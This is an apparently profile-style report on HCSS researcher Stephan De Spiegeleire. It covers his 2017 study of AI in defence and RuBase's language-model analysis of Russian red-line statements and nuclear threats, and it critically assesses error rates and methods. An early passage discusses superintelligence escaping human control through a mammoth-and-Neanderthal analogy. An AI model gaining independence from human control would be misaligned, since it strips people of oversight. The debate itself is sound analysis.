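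The analogy is weaker than it looks, partly because of how De Spiegeleire and his co-authors explain it. They write that Neanderthals were stronger than modern humans and had bigger brains, but still died out. They think the deciding factor was the ability to cooperate with strangers and pass on knowledge. If so, the history is about social organisation at least as much as raw intelligence. AI systems might also turn out to be very good at cooperating and sharing knowledge, since they can exchange information quickly and run as many copies, but this needs its own argument.

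The motives also differ. Early humans hunted mammoths because they needed food, and evolution had given them a drive to survive and spread. An AI system gets its aims from the people who design and train it. They may get those aims badly wrong, but the history of the mammoth doesn't show how likely that is. Mammoths also had no part in designing humans, whereas people can test AI systems, restrict them or decide against building them. The study's call for early preparation only makes sense because of this difference. The analogy still supports a modest but important point, which is that a species that loses its lead in intelligence can't count on keeping control.

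The study recommends the Asilomar principles as "an excellent starting point" for the rules that AI should follow. AI researchers and others agreed on these principles at a conference in California in January 2017. They cover research, ethics and long-term risk, and one is that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

The authors' most original suggestion is political. They ask who will be humanity's "ambassador" in the debate about superintelligence, and whether governments could work together on controlling it while building up their own AI. In the summary, they say that small and medium-sized powers may be well placed to start such an effort, but in the conclusion they only ask whether a big or a small country is likelier to do so. They add that the subject might open new ways of engaging with China and Russia.

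A small state has some advantages as a convener, because its rivals have less reason to suspect it of wanting to win the race. But it has little influence over the companies that build the most advanced systems, and the study doesn't say what such a state could offer them or their governments. The Netherlands did something similar on a narrower subject in February 2023, when it hosted an international summit in The Hague on the responsible military use of AI. HCSS now lists a global commission on the same subject among its programmes. There is no sign that the 2017 suggestion led to either.

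### The "killer robots" interview

In August 2017, 116 roboticists and AI researchers, including Elon Musk, signed a letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. According to *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017), the press release said the group wanted an international ban, but the letter itself was more cautious. NOS op 3, a service of the Dutch public broadcaster, then interviewed Sweijs and De Spiegeleire. NOS wanted to know what the signatories feared and whether such weapons already existed, according to HCSS's news item *Komen de 'killer robots' eraan?* ("Are the killer robots coming?", 2017), which doesn't include the two men's replies.

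De Spiegeleire's position therefore has to be inferred from the study, which neither supports nor opposes a ban. He and his co-authors say public unease about machines that kill is understandable, but they also think AI could reduce civilian deaths, for instance by checking a database of aid organisations and recognising that a target is a hospital. They note, however, that such systems make it harder to say who is accountable. They warn that China's armed forces may be more willing than America's to give up human control for speed.

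De Spiegeleire and his co-authors mostly wanted to shift the debate from killer robots to AI for prevention and resilience, which they thought would be more productive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, the HCSS web page that introduced the study, contrasts such a debate with the "heated discussions" about killer robots. That position is convenient for a study that recommends small countries not concentrate on weapons. It also leaves a gap, because a country that buys combat AI from its allies still has to decide how much autonomy to accept.

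### Influence

The study's effect on Dutch policy is hard to show. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors were encouraged that the defence ministry was already moving in their direction, and they mention the 2017 Future Force Conference, which the minister and the chief of defence organised around the ecosystem idea. But these developments came before the study, so they can't be a result of it.

The clearest later use of the study is by HCSS itself, in a risk-analysis note that cites it and adopts its three levels of AI. HCSS wrote the note for a November 2017 workshop at The Hague Security Delta, a Dutch network of security organisations. The note focuses on narrow AI and says that even optimists put general AI decades away, although the study had noted that Ray Kurzweil of Google expected machines smarter than people by 2029.

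There is little evidence of the study's influence outside the Netherlands. The journal *Connections* has a database entry for De Spiegeleire and colleagues that lists one citing article, a 2020 piece by Oleksandr Polischuk about an ecosystem platform for Ukraine's defence and security sector. Such a list probably misses many citations elsewhere.

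## Using artificial intelligence to study Russia, 2018 to 2026

### Why RuBase began

HCSS runs the research programme RuBase with the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. The programme builds datasets and tools for studying Russia's international behaviour. HCSS said it started RuBase because the West had lost much of its expertise on Russia after the Cold War. De Spiegeleire leads the programme with Adam Stulberg, a Georgia Tech specialist on Russian security whose years as a RAND consultant overlapped with De Spiegeleire's first period there. HCSS planned to continue its conventional research on Russia and to test whether machine learning, which had contributed much to the life sciences, could also help explain Russia's foreign policy.

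In 2020, De Spiegeleire complained that the study of great powers rested with "prima donnas", experts who had spent decades on these countries and advised governments despite reaching different conclusions. He wrote that very few of them were trying to build a shared and rigorous body of knowledge, and he included himself in the criticism.

The complaint is fair, but a dataset still relies on experts to decide what counts as a threat. In RuBase, that falls largely to two men who, as Sweijs noted in 2023, had each studied Russia for over forty years. The improvement is that they have to write down their definitions, so other people can see them and disagree.

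Two American funders backed the programme. In September 2017, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gave Georgia Tech a grant for research on Russia's foreign policy. Its grants page, *Georgia Tech Research Corporation*, also lists grants in 2019 and 2022 but gives no amounts. The Pentagon's Minerva programme added $1.91 million in 2019. According to Georgia Tech's *Center for International Strategy, Technology, and Policy Awarded $1.9 Million Grant*, this paid for research until September 2022 on how Russia and China use economic ties to coerce other countries.

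The Pentagon has since closed Minerva, as Evans (2025), a researcher who lost funding from the department, wrote in an op-ed. RuBase's Minerva grant was due to end three years earlier, so the closure mainly removes a possible source of new money. Carnegie's latest grant, from December 2024, supports a related project, StratBase, which covers the war in Ukraine, Russia's relations with China and the future of European security. The 24-month grant ends in December 2026.

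### From hand annotation to language models

The team began by collecting documents on particular policy questions and combining them with surveys of elite opinion, economic and military statistics, and databases of events compiled from news reports. In 2020 HCSS arranged to use annotation software from LightTag, a Berlin company. Annotators attach labels to passages, for example marking a sentence as a threat and noting whom it threatens. The software let several people label the same texts and settle their disagreements.

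Labelled passages serve as training material for supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from the examples how to label new texts. The team also used unsupervised learning, in which a program groups texts by their wording without any labels. Ukrainian analysts at HCSS did much of the work. Several of them joined De Spiegeleire in a systematic review of research on deterrence. The review, *(Russian) Deterrence, we hardly know ye…* by De Spiegeleire, Batoh and colleagues, examined whether scholars mean the same thing by "deterrence".

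By 2025 the team had turned to large language models. These need few or no labelled examples, because researchers can describe the categories in ordinary language and have the model apply them to each passage. This saves months of work, but researchers still need passages labelled by hand to measure the model's mistakes. That check is easy to skip when training no longer requires labelled passages.

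### The 2025 study of Russia's military recovery

In 2017 De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs expected AI to take over some of the policy analysis in defence ministries. De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko tried something close to this in *A Militarily Regenerated Russia as a Future Threat to NATO?* (2025), written under a framework agreement with the Royal Netherlands Army. They studied how Russians discuss the rebuilding of their armed forces and their country's intentions towards NATO, using more than 197,000 Russian-language documents, including military journals, newspapers, academic work, podcasts and posts by military bloggers.

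The work depended on taxonomies, classification schemes with categories and subcategories. The researchers developed them in repeated exchanges with several language models. One scheme sorted material on military recovery under headings such as manpower, industry, logistics and doctrine. Another sorted signs of Russia's intentions by field and by whether they looked benign, malign or ambiguous.

The more informative findings concern recovery. Russian writers discussed changing how non-commissioned officers are trained, based on lessons from the war, and the return of old T-62 tanks from storage. They also described volunteers filling gaps in vehicle transport and mechanics stripping equipment for spare parts, which suggests that official logistics were under strain. On NATO, the study reports discussion of 10 to 15 new divisions along Russia's western borders and of arms production well beyond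 what the war in Ukraine required. Russian writers often presented such measures as defensive.

Other findings are harder to accept as descriptions of what Russians write. According to the executive summary, Russian sources discuss "fake news aimed at discrediting NATO" and economic influence through corruption. Russian officials rarely describe their own policy in those words. Some of the documents may come from critics of the government or repeat Western accusations to deny them, or the models may have translated Russian arguments into Western vocabulary. The summary quotes none of the passages, so a reader can't tell which. The models' training is another reason for doubt. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a study of how language models handle Russian disinformation, argues that training texts in Russian, Ukrainian and English probably contain systematically different accounts of the region's history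 and politics.

De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko called the study a proof of concept and its findings illustrative. Language models had judged the results and people had reviewed small samples, but the two wrote that these checks were "insufficient for drawing definitive policy conclusions". They added that the team had since made substantial progress on a better evaluation system.

They also claimed that others can repeat their work because their method leaves a clear path from raw data to conclusions. This is only partly true of the models they used. For *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, researchers ran closed reasoning models twice on the same texts, and a small fraction of the labels changed. Open models gave the same answer every time once the researchers turned off randomness in their output.

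The title page lists seven models from Meta, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3, after De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko. It assigns responsibility for the contents "solely" to the authors, which in practice means the two men, because software can't be held responsible. Newer models have superseded all seven, so a repeat of the study today would probably contain fewer errors, but only a test against known answers could establish how many.

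### HCSS's rules for generative AI

HCSS already had a manual for such work when the study came out. Sweijs, Jesse Kommandeur and Abe de Ruijter wrote *Augmentation, Not Substitution*, which HCSS published in October 2024. De Spiegeleire, the institute's most ambitious user of AI, was not a co-author. The manual's main rule is that AI should help analysts, not replace them. It sets out ten maxims based on six principles: confidentiality, transparency, authenticity, reliability, integrity and ingenuity.

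In August 2026, *Think First, Prompt Second* (Kommandeur, Romansky and colleagues, 2026) replaced the manual with a code of eight guidelines. The code is more specific than the manual about work like RuBase. Under the code, researchers should test an automated process on difficult cases and, where possible, on samples with known answers. They should also record the model version and instructions they used, and be suspicious when a model agrees with them, because agreement does not show that its output is correct.

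The code also introduces four labels: no AI, AI-supported, AI-driven and AI-orchestrated. In AI-supported work a person does the core analysis, while in AI-driven work the model does much of it under a person's supervision. The 2025 study would probably count as AI-driven, since models processed the documents, analysed them and helped write the report. HCSS applied the same label to its announcement of the code, also called *Think First, Prompt Second*, which AI drafted and a human editor checked. Readers still need error rates to judge whether labelled work is correct.

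### How the red-lines research works

On 10 March 2026 Stulberg and De Spiegeleire presented RuBase's research on Russian "red lines" at the Fletcher School of Tufts University. Red lines are warnings that some Western action, such as supplying a new kind of missile to Ukraine, would go too far. Stulberg had described an earlier stage of the research in January 2025, in a talk titled *Putin's Red Lines* at the James Martin Center.

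Western analysts disagree about what the warnings mean. Some think Moscow is bluffing and want to keep expanding aid to Ukraine, while others think it is willing to escalate and advise restraint. A third group sees the warnings as brinkmanship meant to push the West towards a compromise. According to Georgia Tech's report of the talk, *Applying AI to Decipher Putin's Red Lines*, the speakers objected that all three views assume Russian leaders reason like Western strategists.

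They preferred to explain the warnings through reflexive control, a Soviet concept that means shaping an opponent's beliefs so that he freely chooses what suits you. A vague red line could serve this purpose, because a government that doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it.

HCSS had already compared Moscow's words with its actions in the 2014 study of assertiveness. This time the team worked on a much larger scale, in six steps.

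1. **Collection.** Automated tools downloaded about 250,000 documents from 36 official Russian sources, including the Kremlin's website, government agencies and channels on the messaging service Telegram.
2. **Filtering.** A language model scanned segments of these documents and flagged any that might contain a red-line statement or a nuclear threat.
3. **Coding.** The flagged segments went through a second round of classification on about 30 dimensions, such as who issued the warning, whom it addressed and how intense it was.
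4. **Human checks.** Researchers reviewed the models' classifications throughout. The result was a dataset of 1,924 red-line statements and 357 nuclear threats.
5. **Linking.** The team combined the statements with about 30 other datasets on the war, covering such things as military aid, sanctions, territorial control and refugee flows. It turned the combined data into a temporal knowledge graph, a network of dated facts. Each fact is a "triple" that joins two things by a relationship, for example "Germany – supplies tanks to – Ukraine". The graph has 1.1 million triples.
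6. **Pattern-finding.** A graph neural network searched 210 weekly snapshots of this graph for patterns over time.

A graph neural network is a machine-learning program for data that form a network. It represents each person, country or event as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using the lists of the items linked to it. After a few rounds, the numbers for a Russian statement also reflect the aid deliveries or attacks connected with it. The team's model has 5.1 million parameters, the values training adjusts. The 210 weeks come to just over four years, roughly the time between the full-scale invasion and the talk.

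The main finding was that red-line statements mostly follow rather than precede Western actions. They tend to be formulaic replies to political decisions or military aid. Nuclear threats correlate more strongly with Ukrainian military action, especially attacks on Russian territory, and the speakers thought these threats carried more weight.

Stulberg and De Spiegeleire also described a cycle in which the West sends aid, Moscow issues a warning, Western media amplify it, and Western governments respond by sending more aid. They concluded that the warnings are self-defeating.

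### How reliable is the dataset?

Red-line statements are rare, so even a good filter can produce mostly errors. Suppose the filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 250,000 documents. That would produce about 2,500 false hits, more than all the red-line statements and nuclear threats combined (2,281). If each genuine statement were in its own document, over half of the flagged documents would be wrong. Later checks that removed 95 per cent of the false hits would leave 125, or about 5 per cent of the finished dataset. The quality of the dataset therefore depends heavily on these checks. The real filter worked on segments, which outnumber documents, so the same error rate would produce even more false hits.

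Missed statements are harder to detect. If the filter missed one genuine statement in five, about 570 would be scattered among the nearly 250,000 rejected documents. A researcher who read 1,000 rejected documents at random would find two or three. The team would have to read many thousands to estimate the loss with any precision.

Georgia Tech describes the human checks as rigorous but gives no error rates for either kind of mistake, and the team does not appear to have published any elsewhere. This is the most serious gap in the research, because outsiders can't judge how well the checks worked. The checks are still a clear advance on the small samples of the 2025 study.

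A rival dataset of nuclear signals could help. Researchers at the German institute SWP, where De Spiegeleire worked in the 1990s, and at the Peace Research Center Prague collected it by hand. *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics* (Horovitz and Smetana) describes more than 400 statements and actions by Russia and the West, sorted into eight categories for each side. Perkovich (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from RuBase's funder, praised the researchers behind an earlier, 257-page version.

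Horovitz and Smetana acknowledge that their chronology isn't exhaustive and that coding involves subjective judgement. Its dates are also confusing, because the dashboard covers autumn 2021 to January 2025, while the data record, *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in the War Against Ukraine* (2026), gives February 2022 to November 2025. But anyone can download the full dataset and read the definition of every category. Stulberg and De Spiegeleire also called for open data at the talk, while HCSS, in its *Russia Knowledge Database*, asks organisations that want to use RuBase's tools to get in touch.

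Comparing the two collections' totals can't confirm either one, because they count different things. The SWP chronology includes Western statements, missile tests and reassuring remarks, whereas RuBase's 357 items are all Russian nuclear threats. Definitions matter even more for red lines. Kyiv Post reported only 24 red-line statements by Russian officials in 2022 and 15 in 2023, a tiny fraction of RuBase's total even allowing for the longer period. A better comparison would look in RuBase for every nuclear threat by a Russian official in the SWP chronology. The share missing would roughly measure how much the filter overlooked, but would probably underestimate it, since hand collectors tend to find the famous statements.

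### Do the warnings follow Western actions?

The speakers reported their main finding with 99.9 per cent confidence. This usually means that so strong a pattern would appear by chance at most once in a thousand tries if the timing of statements were unrelated to Western actions. The figure does not account for mislabelled statements or for how the researchers matched statements to events.

The matching is difficult because Western governments acted so often. Suppose again that they announce something in four weeks out of five, at random. A Russian statement then has a 96 per cent chance of an announcement in the two weeks before it, and the same chance of one in the two weeks after. Almost every statement would look like a reaction. Sound evidence of a reaction would be that statements cluster more closely after announcements than before them. The speakers evidently compared the two directions,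 but Georgia Tech's report doesn't include their method.

The findings also depend on which Western event is treated as the start of an action. Allies argued in public for months about tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles before sending them. A Russian warning during such a debate is both a reaction to the proposal and an attempt to prevent the delivery. Horovitz and Smetana put Western hints about future policy and formal decisions in separate categories. If RuBase dates an action from the first hint, the warnings that follow will look like reactions, but many of the same warnings will look like attempts at deterrence if it dates the action from the decision.

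A larger problem is that a successful threat leaves no Western action to count. If a government privately considers supplying a missile but drops the idea because a Russian warning frightens it, the data contain only the warning. Every failed warning is recorded along with the delivery that followed, so a dataset of this kind will make threats look less effective than they are. Threats may also have delayed aid without stopping it, and a six-month delay can matter a great deal in a war.

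The SWP chronology supplies some of this missing evidence, because it records Western governments' assurances that they do not plan to send troops or certain weapons, such as Germany's Taurus missile. A public refusal doesn't show whether fear of Russia caused it, though. Cabinet minutes might, but they will stay secret for decades.

For these reasons, the finding on timing is more credible than the claim that the warnings are self-defeating. Western aid may have grown because Ukraine needed more, and Russian warnings may have followed each increase without causing any.

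The link with reflexive control is weaker still. Stulberg was already using the concept in January 2025, so it did not come from the network. Formulaic replies to past events look at least as much like bureaucratic routine as like a subtle plan to manipulate the West. The theory is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can read both clear and confusing statements as manipulation. The network has more than four parameters for every triple, so it could learn the peculiarities of these four years instead of a general pattern. Researchers normally guard against this by testing a network on data they kept out of its training, but Georgia Tech's report mentions no such test.

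### The Paris workshop and newer work

On 28 March 2026, less than three weeks after the Fletcher talk, the team held a workshop at IRSEM, the French defence ministry's institute for strategic research. The programme (RuBase, 2026) refers to "50,000+ Russian official statements", while the figure in the talk was about 250,000 documents. There is no explanation in the programme, but the smaller number may come from an earlier stage of the work or count something different. With 50,000 documents, the hypothetical 1 per cent error would produce 500 false hits instead of 2,500.

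Participants first saw the red-lines research as an example, then two newer projects. WACKO traces ideas from Russian strategic philosophers into current debate, and Transparent Battlefield combines texts with data on military events. Participants could also explore interactive charts on other subjects, including Russian views of Western deterrence (Glass Wall) and Russia's military use of space.

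The programme's aims go beyond what the March findings support. They include prediction, as the last stage of the red-lines work, and early warning, as one use of the combined data. If red-line statements mostly come after Western actions, they are a poor warning of what Russia will do next. The nuclear threats might be more useful, but there are only 357 of them, and the team has no example of one being carried out because Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in the war.
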